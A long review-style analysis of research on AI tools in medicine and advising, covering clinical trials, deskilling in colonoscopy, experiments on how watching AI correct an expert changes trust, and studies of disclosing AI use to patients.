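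Patients had no way to notice the improvement. They had agreed in writing to take part in research, but they never saw the interface, and the median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. The 826 patients who completed a survey gave a median satisfaction score of 4 in each group. Alastair Denniston, one of the investigators, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that AI can fit into clinical work without undermining patients' trust. The survey measured satisfaction rather than trust, and it could not have detected a reaction to something patients did not see. Satisfaction also did not rise when the diagnoses and plans improved, so it was no guide to the quality of the care.

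The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden provides much stronger evidence that AI can help experts. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two ways of reading mammograms. In the standard method, two radiologists read every image. In the other, AI marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and scored each image for risk, and the score determined whether one or two of them read it. According to Sánchez, the AI-supported method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the standard method, and reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

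Screening can find tumours that would never have caused harm, so detecting more cancers is not always better. A more informative measure is the number of *interval cancers*, those diagnosed between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to show that AI was not appreciably worse. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

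Detection therefore improved, and health probably did too, but the women had no way of knowing. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* states that a woman who attends notices no difference, because the AI is used only after she has gone home. Many Swedish regions have started using the method. If a woman's trust in screening was right before the change, it is now slightly too low.

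In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients and relatives at two Chinese hospitals either to see a specialist as usual or to talk to a chatbot for about three and a half minutes first. The chatbot, which ran on a small version of GPT-4, took a history and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Those who talked to the chatbot were aware of the AI and used it themselves, so they were not clients in the strict sense, but they still depended on what the specialist did with the report.

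Consultations shortened by 28.7%, from 4.4 minutes to 3.1. Yet patients who had used the chatbot alone found communication easier and the doctor more attentive, and their satisfaction averaged 3.99 out of 5, compared with 3.41. The researchers could not tell from the specialists' clinical notes which patients had used the chatbot, and they found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The main outcomes were consultation length, ease of communication and coordination of care, not how soon patients recovered.

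In the Kenyan language-model trial, diagnoses and plans improved and patient satisfaction stayed the same, while in the Chinese one satisfaction improved and decisions did not detectably change. The Chinese patients may have been right to give higher ratings, because a specialist who already knows why someone has come can spend three minutes listening instead of collecting basic facts, and the questions patients answered were largely about that. But their ratings don't show that the specialists had become better at diagnosis.

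### Skill after the tool is switched off

The formula for joint accuracy treats the doctor's own accuracy as fixed, but regular use of a tool might change it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reported the fall in unassisted detection of precancerous growths mentioned earlier. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, all of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI detection system in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

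With the system on, the same doctors found growths in 25.3% of patients. That looks like a benefit compared with 22.4% on the days without AI, but not compared with 28.4% before the system arrived, although the difference from that earlier rate could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the value of AI because the unassisted doctors in them may already have been doing worse than usual.

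The fall has several other possible explanations. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Doctors with more patients may have looked less carefully. The patients were somewhat younger in the second period, though the fall remained after adjustment for age and sex. Detection fell most at the centres where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced growths found per procedure hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed smaller and less dangerous growths.

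Okumura's team, by contrast, found no loss of skill. Its *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in later procedures without AI, which suggests that they had learned from it. Critics had pointed out that doctors working without AI found invasive cancers in more patients (1.8% compared with 0.7%). The team replied that these tumours averaged about two centimetres across, too big for the system to make much difference, and that the two groups of patients probably differed in ways the study had not measured. Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry but not an established effect, and a drop within three months would be surprisingly quick for doctors with an average of 27 years' experience.

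The patients in Poland could not have noticed any of this. The AI system switched on or off according to the date, an ethics committee had waived consent, and about four in five patients were sedated. A missed growth causes no symptoms for years. If the loss of skill is real, patients seen on days without AI trusted doctors who were by then less skilled than their long experience would suggest.

### Whether experts know how well they are doing

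Doctors' confidence in an AI tool may be a poor guide for patients who can't assess the tool themselves. Doctors generally think that AI helps them. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* reports that every clinician surveyed said AI Consult had improved their care, and 75% called the effect substantial. The later trial suggests that they were right about the direction of the effect, but the benefit to patients was too small for it to detect. The Spanish family doctors rated their assistant 4.4 out of 5 for usefulness. In China, 63 of 111 specialists singled out the chatbot's preliminary diagnoses as valuable, but the researchers found no sign that these had influenced the specialists' decisions.

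An overall opinion of a tool is different from knowing when a particular answer is wrong. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes *metacognitive sensitivity* as the degree to which someone's confidence distinguishes their more accurate judgements from their less accurate ones. If a doctor was underconfident, and consulting AI raises her confidence by the same amount on every case, she may become better calibrated on average. But her confidence would be no more useful than before to a patient deciding whether to seek a second opinion.

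In a randomized trial, *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model included the right diagnosis among their top five suggestions 91.2% of the time, compared with 47.1% for those without one. Their confidence rose from 5.2 before they used the model to 7 afterwards, while the other group's averaged 6.1. If anything, the students with the model seem to have underestimated how much it helped, because their accuracy was nearly twice the other group's and their confidence only slightly higher.

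In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms with AI. Their confidence changed, usually upwards, in 19.2% of readings, but they changed their classification in only 9.7%. No residents reread the images without AI, so the second look alone may have raised their confidence. These averages cannot show whether confidence rose more on right answers than on wrong ones, which a patient would most want to know.

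The Spanish simulation gives some idea of how reassured a doctor should be when an AI tool agrees with her. Doctors' first diagnosis matched one of the assistant's suggestions in 55% of consultations when they could not see the suggestions and in 73% when they could. The shared diagnosis was right about 71% of the time in both conditions. Doctors who saw the suggestions would therefore have felt confirmed more often, but they would still have been wrong in more than a quarter of those cases. The error rate would be lower for ordinary patients because the simulated cases were unusually hard.

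Some doctors are aware of the danger. *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* reports interviews with trainee general practitioners in Germany, who warned that agreement from AI can create a false sense of security. Most had seen AI invent facts or references, and three described times when it had nearly swayed them too far. Most also insisted that the decision remained theirs, but that may not be enough protection, since the physicians in Pakistan were also free to ignore ChatGPT.

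### How far the results apply to newer models

By late 2026, most of these tools are old. The trial in Pakistan, the Spanish assistant and AI Consult all used GPT-4o. The Swedish and Polish studies both began in 2021 and used specialised image software. The newest language model in these trials is ChatGPT-5.1, which was used in the study of warning lights. Agweyu and colleagues say that their own results reflect the technology at one moment rather than a fixed level of capability.

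The experiments with planted errors probably carry over best to other models, because they measure how doctors respond to a plausible mistake, whichever model supposedly made it. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so the same tendency to defer does less harm overall. But its remaining errors may be harder to spot, and doctors may check it less after a long run of good answers. None of these trials followed doctors for long enough to find out.

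As tools improve, ignoring their advice does more harm. With a tool that was right 90% of the time, the discriminating doctor from the earlier table raised joint accuracy above the tool's own. If the tool were right 98% of the time and she handled disagreements the same way, joint accuracy would be 95.4%, and her patients would be better off with the tool alone. This already happens. Medical Economics reports that where AI alone did better than people, adding a human to check its work significantly lowered performance. It also cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

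But a tool can be right 98% of the time only if it is given the facts. AI Consult works from what the clinical officer types, and no model can detect a heart murmur if the officer has not listened to the patient's chest. In primary care, the quality of the doctor's examination may limit joint accuracy more than how she uses the tool's advice. With good notes and a strong model, however, a patient in late 2026 may be at greater risk from a doctor who overrules the tool than from one who defers to it.

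## Experiments in which people watch AI correct an expert

Patients in the clinical trials could not see the tool, so they could not adjust their trust in response to it. In the two Colorado State University experiments, people in a client's position could watch AI catch an expert's mistakes. The schedule or scan was always correct in the end, but people still thought less of an expert who had made mistakes.

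### The adviser who missed an invalid course

*Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Draper and colleagues, 2026) described a first version of the advising experiment, with 77 participants. A later version, with 157 participants, gives clearer results.

Participants played a student called Alex Morgan, who was choosing next year's courses in an online chat with an adviser, Sophia. She told Alex which classes were compulsory, recommended some electives and asked whether Alex preferred mornings or afternoons.

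In half of the versions, Sophia failed to notice an invalid course. She also worked either without AI, with an AI assistant she called to check the schedule, or with one that monitored the session and spoke up unasked. If she had made no mistake, the assistant confirmed her choices. Each participant saw one of the six combinations, and all six ended with a valid schedule.

Afterwards, participants rated Sophia on the Muenster Epistemic Trustworthiness Inventory, a questionnaire that Hendriks, Kienhues and Bromme published in 2015 to measure how far laypeople trust an expert's knowledge. Of its 16 pairs of adjectives, seven concern expertise ("qualified" or "unqualified"), five concern integrity ("honest" or "dishonest") and four concern benevolence ("considerate" or "inconsiderate"). Participants also rated three statements on a seven-point scale: that Sophia was trustworthy, that they had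 a good feeling when relying on her, and that they could trust her information. Those who had seen the AI rated the same statements about the AI, and about Sophia and the AI as a team. Everyone also gave a general trust rating out of 100 and said how likely they would be to use Sophia again.

Without AI, general trust averaged 84.6 when Sophia made no mistake and 63.9 when she missed the invalid course. When she called the AI herself, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3. Participants' ratings of her also varied more after a mistake, with a standard deviation of 24 points instead of 17.

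The mistake mainly affected how skilled she seemed. It accounted for 13% of the variation in perceived expertise, 6% in integrity and 4% in benevolence. That seems sensible, since overlooking a course requirement shows a gap in an adviser's knowledge or attention but is little evidence of whether she means well.

Participants trusted the AI about as much when it corrected a mistake as when it confirmed a correct schedule. After a mistake, their trust in the team fell on two of the three statements used to measure it. Kim and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI as carrying out a procedure rather than exercising judgement, because it gave no reasons for its correction and no sign of how confident it was.

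It made no significant difference whether Sophia called the AI or it monitored her automatically. A Bayesian analysis moderately favoured there being no difference, by factors of about 4 to 7 depending on the statement. It is less clear whether AI reduced the loss of trust after a mistake. General trust fell by about 10 points under automatic monitoring, roughly half as much as without AI, but with 22 to 29 people in each group this could be chance. Even if automatic monitoring had prevented the drop entirely, comparing the changes in trust with and without AI would have missed the effect about one time in four.

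The version with 77 participants had led Kim and colleagues to a different conclusion, that calling the AI might make an adviser look less competent, and they recommended automatic monitoring. In that version, advisers who missed a course and then called the AI received the lowest ratings for expertise, 4.99 out of 7, compared with 6.36 for advisers who worked alone and made no mistake. But no adviser in it made a mistake while working without AI, so the researchers could not separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of asking for help. In the larger version, advisers who made a mistake scored 5.20 if they called the AI, 5.45 if it monitored them and 5.37 if they had no AI.

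### The technician who lost the vein

In the second experiment, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) showed their 166 participants a video of the ultrasound scan. The technician's job was to produce a good scan and send it to a specialist for diagnosis, so participants judged how he carried out the scan and never learned whether there was a clot.

The video had two points where the technician could make an error, and in half of the versions he made one at both, either losing track of the vein or producing a poor image. In the first arrangement, automatic monitoring, an AI voice alerted him to the problem without being asked. In the second, he had to ask the AI to check. In the third, he had no AI and looked at a reference book of satisfactory scans. He always corrected his errors and finished with a good scan.

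Kim and colleagues analysed these results together with those of the advising study, 323 participants in all. Errors lowered all eight ratings of the human expert. Perceived expertise fell from 5.81 to 5.05, general trust from 79.3 to 68.2, and willingness to use the expert again from 5.64 to 4.63. These results held up after correction for the number of tests. Errors had no detectable effect on trust in the AI or in the team. But Kim and colleagues did not directly test whether errors affected trust in the expert more than trust in the AI, so that difference is not established.

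Automatic monitoring made the technician seem more expert, which was the most important new result. Ratings of his expertise averaged 5.71 out of 7 under automatic monitoring, 4.99 when he asked the AI for help and 4.61 when he used the book. The rating under automatic monitoring was significantly higher than each of the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. In the advising study, the averages, in the same order, were 5.73, 5.67 and 5.87, with no sign of a difference.

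The table shows how ratings varied with the expert's errors. The advising figure for general trust under automatic monitoring without a mistake is calculated from the scan study's combined averages.

| Rating and arrangement | Adviser, no mistake | Adviser, mistake | Technician, no errors | Technician, two errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Expertise (out of 7)** | | | | |
| No AI | 6.38 | 5.37 | 4.78 | 4.43 |
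| Expert calls AI | 6.13 | 5.20 | 5.41 | 4.57 |
| AI monitors automatically | 6.01 | 5.45 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| **General trust (out of 100)** | | | | |
| No AI | 84.6 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 64.6 |
| Expert calls AI | 83.3 | 67.3 | 69.8 | 67.4 |
| AI monitors automatically | 82.2 | 72.6 | 86.5 | 73.7 |
| **Would use again (out of 7)** | | | | |
| No AI | 6.36 | 4.39 | 4.59 | 4.07 |
| Expert calls AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 4.67 | 4.26 |
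| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 6.21 | 4.86 |

Kim and colleagues interpret the expertise result as a benefit of automatic monitoring rather than a penalty for asking the AI, because the technician who asked was judged no less expert than the one without AI. But the technician without AI also stopped twice to look something up, even in the versions where he made no errors. Automatic monitoring was the only condition in which he never had to ask for help. An equally good explanation is that people think less of a technician who visibly checks his work, whether he consults a book or an AI.

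This would also help explain why the two studies differ. An adviser who worked without AI and made no mistake showed no comparable uncertainty, and she received the highest expertise rating in the table. Testing a technician who finishes a good scan without checking anything would help decide between the two explanations. If people rated him as highly as the automatically monitored technician, the apparent benefit of monitoring would reflect a penalty for stopping to check.

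### Whether people would return to the technician

After an error-free scan, people rated their willingness to return to the technician at 6.21 out of 7 if he was automatically monitored, compared with 4.67 if he had asked the AI and 4.59 if he had used the book. After a scan with errors, the differences were smaller and could be due to chance.

This result is exploratory. In the main analysis, the test of whether the effect of the arrangement depended on both the setting and the expert's errors narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). Kim and colleagues then tried statistical models better suited to a seven-point scale, which gave stronger evidence. In one, the odds of a higher rating after an error-free scan were 7.8 times as high under automatic monitoring as with the book, though the true ratio could plausibly be from about 3 to 21. A new experiment would need to confirm the effect before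 a hospital relied on it.

Participants also disagreed sharply about technicians who asked the AI and made no errors, which the average doesn't show. Of the 27 people who saw such a technician, 14 rated their willingness to return at 6 or 7, and seven rated it at 1 or 2. Some participants commented that asking the AI suggested inexperience or dependence, while others thought it cautious and conscientious, which may explain the split. Only a few people left comments, and Kim and colleagues treat them as anecdotes.

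### Whether these reactions are calibrated

Trusting Sophia less after she misses a course is reasonable, because the mistake is evidence about her. How much the mistake should matter to a student depends on whether she will have the AI's help next time.

Suppose half of all advisers overlook 5% of invalid courses and the other half overlook 25%. A student who has watched an adviser overlook one should expect her to overlook about 22%, and a student who has watched her catch one should expect about 14%. If an AI assistant catches 90% of whatever she overlooks, the first student should expect only about 2.2% of invalid courses to get through, and the second about 1.4%. Her mistake is therefore hardly a reason to avoid her when she has the assistant, though it would be a good one if she worked alone.

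People seem to have made roughly this distinction. In the scan study, they also rated how willing they would be to return to the technician and the AI together. When the AI monitored him automatically, the average was 5.54 if he had made no errors and 5.21 if he had made two. When he asked the AI for help, the average was 4.48 with no errors and 4.44 with two. People in the advising study were asked only whether they would use Sophia again, so their lower ratings after a mistake don't show that anyone rejected the arrangement as a whole.

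People's failure to trust the AI more when it caught a mistake is harder to defend. An assistant that approved every schedule would also have confirmed Sophia's correct ones, so confirmation is weak evidence that the assistant works. Catching an invalid course is much stronger evidence. However, participants knew that the AI was there to oversee the adviser and may have expected it to catch mistakes. They also had to rely on Sophia's or the assistant's claim that the course was invalid.

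The scan study provides the clearest sign of poor calibration. The technician who made two errors under automatic monitoring received slightly higher average ratings on all eight measures than the technician who made none but checked the book. Each difference could be due to chance, but the ratings would still have given a patient no reason to prefer the technician who made no errors. Replacing the book with automatic monitoring raised perceived expertise by 1.1 points on average, while making two errors lowered it by only 0.7.

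One could reply that the AI monitors the entire scan automatically, whereas the book helps only at the two points where the technician opens it. If the AI flags two problems and nothing else, the rest of the scan was probably fine. That is a good reason to trust the scan more, but a much weaker reason to think the technician is more skilled.

Neither experiment can show whether trust follows joint competence, because the AI was never wrong and the expert always followed its corrections, so the two always reached a good result together. If an AI wrongly told an adviser to remove a valid course and she did, the student would see the same sequence of events as in a helpful correction, and would presumably trust her less because of a mistake she hadn't made.

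No one in these experiments watched an expert overrule the AI, either. Other research suggests that people can judge experts harshly for wrongly overruling AI. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), an experiment with more than 1,300 mock jurors suggests that a radiologist can fare worse in court for missing something that AI found than for missing it without AI.

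Each participant also had only one encounter with the expert. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* explains why a single rating can mislead. People's trust depends heavily on how much they trusted just before, usually changes more after failures than after successes, and tends to settle as they become familiar with a system. These findings concern automation, but they suggest that a student who had already had ten good meetings with Sophia would react less strongly to one mistake than a stranger would.

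The participants were online volunteers who had nothing at stake. In the scan study, 83% used AI at least weekly, and only eight of the 166 were 65 or older. The patients in the Belgian prostate cancer study, many of whom knew little about AI, might react differently to a synthetic voice correcting the person scanning their leg.

### Making the consultation less visible

One participant in the scan study thought the technician should not ask the AI aloud whether his scan was correct, but could receive its alerts on his screen and describe the process to the patient as a routine check before finishing. Building on this idea, Kim and colleagues suggest that a clinic could tell patients that AI contributes to a scan without showing them whether the technician or the AI initiated a particular check. They add that this would not justify concealing AI involvement that matters to the patient, and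 that what patients should see depends on the risk, the rules of the profession and what is relevant to their decisions.

Hiding the AI would appeal to experts because patients would think better of them. Neither experiment hid AI that was in use, but the advising study allows a rough estimate of the effect. If the AI had silently alerted Sophia to the invalid course before she recommended it, the student would have seen the same thing as a student whose adviser worked without AI and made no mistake. General trust in that case was 84.6, compared with averages of 67.3 and 72.6 among participants who watched the AI make the correction, so hiding it might raise trust in the adviser by 12 to 17 points. Students would then trust the adviser's own ability too much, although their trust in the final schedule might be about right.

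The main objection is that less visible consultation removes evidence about how the work was done, and clients already have little of that. Who starts the check can matter a great deal. Suppose a technician takes 100 scans, 20 of which are faulty, and the AI recognises 90% of the faulty scans it examines. If it examines every scan, two faulty ones get through. If it examines only the scans he asks about, and he suspects a problem in half of the faulty ones, 11 get through. The technician in the video always asked at the right moments, but a real patient would have good reason to prefer a clinic where the AI checks every scan.

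When people are told how an expert used AI, they take it into account. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes an experiment in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who found no bleeding in a brain scan although AI had flagged the scan as abnormal. His conclusion was the same in both versions of the case, but nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty if he looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it, compared with 53% if he had also looked before he saw the AI's result. The more lenient verdict makes some sense, since doctors who form their own opinion first seem less likely to defer to AI.

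However, patients may misread what they see. Participants who watched a technician ask the AI for help on an error-free scan disagreed about whether this was a good sign. If technicians lose patients' respect by asking for help, some may also ask less often than they should, and hiding the requests could then lead to better scans. A clinic could avoid much of this problem by telling patients in advance that software checks every scan. Patients would then know the most useful fact about the process and would not have to guess what a particular request meant. This would be honest only if the software did check every scan. If a technician asked for a check because he was unsure, calling it routine would mislead the patient about the very thing the objection concerns.

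### When trust spreads from one stage to another

Clients can often judge some parts of an expert's work but not others. A student can tell whether his adviser remembered that he prefers mornings, but not whether she applied the degree requirements correctly. If he uses the parts he can judge as a guide to the rest, his trust in one stage of the work extends to others.

For machines with several parts, this is the question of functional specificity. Lopez (2022), in *Enhancing component specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, calls trust *component-specific* if a failure in one part of a car's automation lowers trust only in that part, and *system-wide* if it also lowers trust in the other parts. Mehta and Rice, in *System Wide Trust*, asked 392 participants about a flight on which the automatic oxygen masks had failed, to find out whether the failure would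 lower trust in the people on board as well as in other equipment. In the Colorado State experiments, the expert's errors did not detectably lower trust in the AI, so trust was closer to component-specific.

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested directly whether trust spreads from tasks people can judge to tasks they cannot. They showed 300 people a series of shapes or animals, each with an AI's identification, and asked whether the AI was right. Half were familiar, such as a rectangle or a horse. The others were obscure animals such as the markhor, or shapes with invented names such as "pyrangle". The AI was right 80% of the time in the first ten trials, 20% in the next ten and 80% in the last ten. Nobody told the participants which answers were correct.

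Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar item if it had just been right about a familiar one than if it had just made an obvious mistake. The odds of accepting were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals. For shapes, someone who accepted half of the AI's answers after an obvious mistake would accept about 62% after a correct answer about a familiar item.

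This rule is reasonable if the AI is about as good at both kinds of task. Pareek and colleagues warn that it produces unjustified trust or distrust if the AI is much better at one than the other. In their experiment, the rule did not noticeably help. Participants were right about the AI's answers on unfamiliar items only half the time, no better than guessing.

These people used the AI themselves, and the same AI answered both kinds of question. When an expert uses a hidden tool, the client faces an extra difficulty, because one of them may do the work he can judge and the other the work he can't. Sophia may remember a student's timetable preferences while software checks the degree requirements. If the student assumes that she does both, her good memory will increase his trust in work she hasn't done. He has less reason to make this mistake if he knows that software does the checking, but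 the experiment did not test whether such knowledge stops trust from spreading.

Pareek and colleagues also found that a message from the AI could affect how much trust recovered. Between the second and third sets of trials, some participants read a message in which the AI apologised, denied responsibility, promised to do better or announced that its model had been updated. The AI was then equally accurate for everyone, but people who had read about an update ended up trusting it more than they had at the beginning. A promise to do better restored no more trust than no message. If clients react in the same way, a clinic that announces new software could gain their trust even if its diagnoses have not improved.

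## Experiments in which people are told that an expert uses AI

In other experiments, people learn that an expert uses AI but don't see it at work, and the results seem to contradict each other. People trust a doctor less if they hear only that she uses AI. But they trust an AI-assisted diagnosis more if they learn that the AI is accurate. The loss of trust can also disappear if they learn that the doctor made up her own mind first.

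### A mention of AI and nothing else

Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025), in *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, showed 1,276 American adults advertisements, like those on billboards or social media, for fictitious family doctors. One version did not mention AI. The others said that the doctor used AI for administration, diagnosis or treatment, but did not say how good the AI was.

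When AI was not mentioned, participants rated the doctor an average of 3.85 out of 5 for competence, 3.88 for trustworthiness and 4.00 for empathy. When they were told that the doctor used AI for diagnosis, the averages were 3.66, 3.62 and 3.82, and willingness to make an appointment fell from 3.61 to 3.16. Mentioning AI for administration also lowered all four ratings, although using software for paperwork does not obviously make a doctor worse at medicine. Ratings did not differ significantly between the three kinds of AI.

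The effects are fairly small, between 0.16 and 0.41 standard deviations. If one person who saw the plain advertisement and one who saw an AI version were picked at random, the first would have the higher opinion of the doctor roughly 55% to 61% of the time. If mentioning AI made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

Chen and Cui (2025), in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, found a larger effect. They asked 1,762 American adults to imagine consulting "Doctor M", who had average experience and expertise in treating their illness. Some people read nothing about AI, and others read that the doctor never used it. The rest read that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT", either moderately or extensively, to evaluate symptoms and decide on treatments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the intention to see the doctor averaged 0.50 with no mention of AI, 0.63 for no use, 0.34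 for moderate use and 0.30 for extensive use.

Chen and Cui's main estimate, a difference of about 0.25, compares the two AI groups with the other two combined. One of those other groups read that the doctor never uses AI, which few doctors announce. The difference is about 0.18 when the AI groups are compared only with people who read nothing about AI. On the same scale, that is still about 1.6 times the fall in willingness to see a doctor who advertised diagnostic AI. The mention of ChatGPT may be one reason for the larger effect, since people may think worse of a doctor who consults a general chatbot than of one who uses medical software.

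Neither group read that the doctor used AI, yet their averages were 0.50 and 0.63. People may have given Doctor M credit for refusing AI, or they may have suspected that the doctor whose description didn't mention it was using it. If suspicion explained the whole gap, the averages would fit people who thought this doctor had about a 40% chance of using AI. Hidden use by some doctors could then lower trust in every doctor who doesn't mention AI, including those who don't use it.

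The loss of trust was similar across age, sex, education and political party. It was smaller among people who often used AI themselves. It seemed larger among those who rated their own knowledge of AI highly, though that could be due to chance.

The penalty also appears outside medicine. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that he used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18% less when their advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still declined when the disclosure said that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed its output.

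### Older computer aids

People were already wary of computers in medicine before chatbots. In an experiment that Longoni and colleagues published in 2019, 40% of participants signed up for a free stress diagnosis when a human would make it, and 26% when a computer would. According to *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, both groups read the same information about accuracy. *Patients' Perceptions Toward Human–Artificial Intelligence Interaction in Health Care* reports that most people in this research preferred a human even at a higher risk of misdiagnosis.

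In that experiment the computer replaced the human. A closer comparison for a doctor who uses AI is a doctor who uses a risk calculator, a simple formula that turns facts such as age and smoking into a probability of disease. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues (2026) gave 1,185 American adults six scenarios, such as deciding whether to have a lung biopsy. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a calculator or a doctor with AI. Participants first read that a calculator's predictions are easy to explain, whereas AI predictions are not always.

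Using a calculator lowered trust in a doctor's recommendation, and using AI lowered it more. If four people trust her unaided recommendation for every one who distrusts it, Rossi and colleagues' estimates imply that the ratio would fall to about three to one with a calculator and to less than two to one with AI. Part of the penalty therefore seems to apply to any visible aid.

People's stated intentions differed much less than their trust ratings. The odds that they said they would take the recommended action were 16% lower when the doctor used AI than when the doctor used a calculator. They were about 5% lower than when the doctor worked alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When people chose directly between the three, the largest group preferred the doctor with a calculator, although the doctor alone had received the most trust. A fall in trust ratings is therefore weak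 evidence that patients will reject the advice.

### Being found out

An expert who worries about this penalty may not disclose their AI use, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust drops further if someone else reveals it, for instance after running the work through an AI detector. Long (2025) reports a similar trade-off in *The disclosure dilemma*, an experiment with 1,500 people on public health messages. When the source disclosed AI use at the start, people found the message less credible and retained 17% less of the information, but the institution kept its credibility. When the AI use came out afterwards, the source lost a good deal of trust.

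Experts may still choose not to disclose their AI use, even though being exposed reduces trust more. Suppose that clients' trust in an expert falls by 20% if he tells them and by 30% if he is exposed. An expert who cares only about being trusted does better to keep quiet unless the chance of exposure is above two thirds. Even if exposure reduced trust by 60%, he would do better to keep quiet unless that chance was above one third. In Long's experiment, people didn't suspect AI in professional-quality messages unless someone told them, and a patient who hears only his doctor's conclusion has even less evidence to judge by.

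A client who finds out that an expert used AI also learns that she concealed it. The concealment is some evidence that she puts her own reputation before the client's wish to know, so the client can reasonably trust her less even if her advice was excellent. This evidence is weaker if she had no reason to think the client would care, as when a doctor looks something up and doesn't mention it.

### Information about how good the AI is

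Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, gave people much more information. They asked 3,000 American adults to imagine that they had a rash, which could be dry skin, psoriasis or scabies. A booth at a medical facility would photograph the rash, and an AI model would make an initial diagnosis. Each person saw six pairs of visits and chose one visit from each pair. The visits varied at random in how accurate the AI was, who had approved it, what data its makers had trained it on and whether a clinician was present.

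The table shows how much each feature changed the chance that people chose a visit, averaged over the other features. Ratings of trust in the diagnosis followed much the same pattern.

| Feature of the visit | Compared with | Change in choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI better than a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +32.5 |
| AI about as good as a specialist | AI worse than a general practitioner | +24.8 |
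| AI about as good as a general practitioner | AI worse than a general practitioner | +19.1 |
| Clinician present | No clinician | +18.4 |
| AI trained on representative data | No information about the data | +11.9 |
| Approval by the US Food and Drug Administration | No such approval | +11.1 |
| Certification by the Mayo Clinic | No such certification | +11.1 |
| Certification by the local hospital | No such certification | +7.8 |

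Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most, but this depends on the range of performance they offered. The 32.5-point difference is between the best AI and one that is worse than a general practitioner, which few clinics would knowingly buy. Improving the AI from the level of a general practitioner to better than a specialist added 13.4 points, less than having a clinician present added.

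Every visit in the experiment by Bracic and colleagues used AI, so its results are compatible with those of experiments in which disclosure lowered trust. Bracic and colleagues compared good AI with bad, whereas Reis and colleagues compared a doctor who mentioned AI with one who did not. A person could lose some trust on hearing that a doctor uses AI, and regain some or all of it on hearing that the AI is excellent. Neither experiment shows whether the gain would outweigh the loss.

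Accuracy is a direct measure of performance, while certification relies on someone else's judgement of it. Bracic and colleagues point out that only local testing can show whether an AI system works well in the place that uses it. Yet certification by the local hospital had the smallest positive effect on people's choices. People may be wrong to give it so little weight, given how badly the Epic Sepsis Model performed outside its maker's tests. But they might reasonably doubt a hospital's verdict on a product it has already decided to use.

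A clinician's presence is even harder to interpret, because participants did not learn what the clinician did with the AI's diagnosis. Of the four doctors in the earlier table, who all used the same tool, one was right 92.8% of the time and another 77.2%, and both would count as "present". Participants seem to have assumed that a clinician would catch the AI's mistakes and add few of her own.

In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern among 340 American patients. The patients compared information labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, oversight by a healthcare provider and a stated advantage over usual care each made people 14% to 19% more likely to trust the device. Details about data privacy and the management of safety problems had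 less influence. The patients would have worn the watch themselves, so the result applies less directly to people whose doctor uses a tool they cannot see.

People respond to accuracy when someone tells them about it, but they are much worse at detecting it in the advice itself. Digital Health Insights describes an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 300 people read answers to medical questions without knowing who had written them. Some answers came from doctors, some were AI answers that doctors had verified as accurate, and some were AI answers with errors or unsuitable recommendations. People rated the AI answers as more trustworthy and valid than the doctors' answers, even when the AI was wrong. A patient whose doctor passes on a fluent but mistaken AI answer would probably also struggle to detect the error.

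### Information about how the doctor uses it

The two German experiments by Schaffernak and colleagues varied how decisions were made, not how well. In the first, trust in the medical decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 when the eye doctor used no AI, 5.37 when AI highlighted features in the retinal images and 5.00 when it also suggested a diagnosis. Only the suggested diagnosis made a significant difference.

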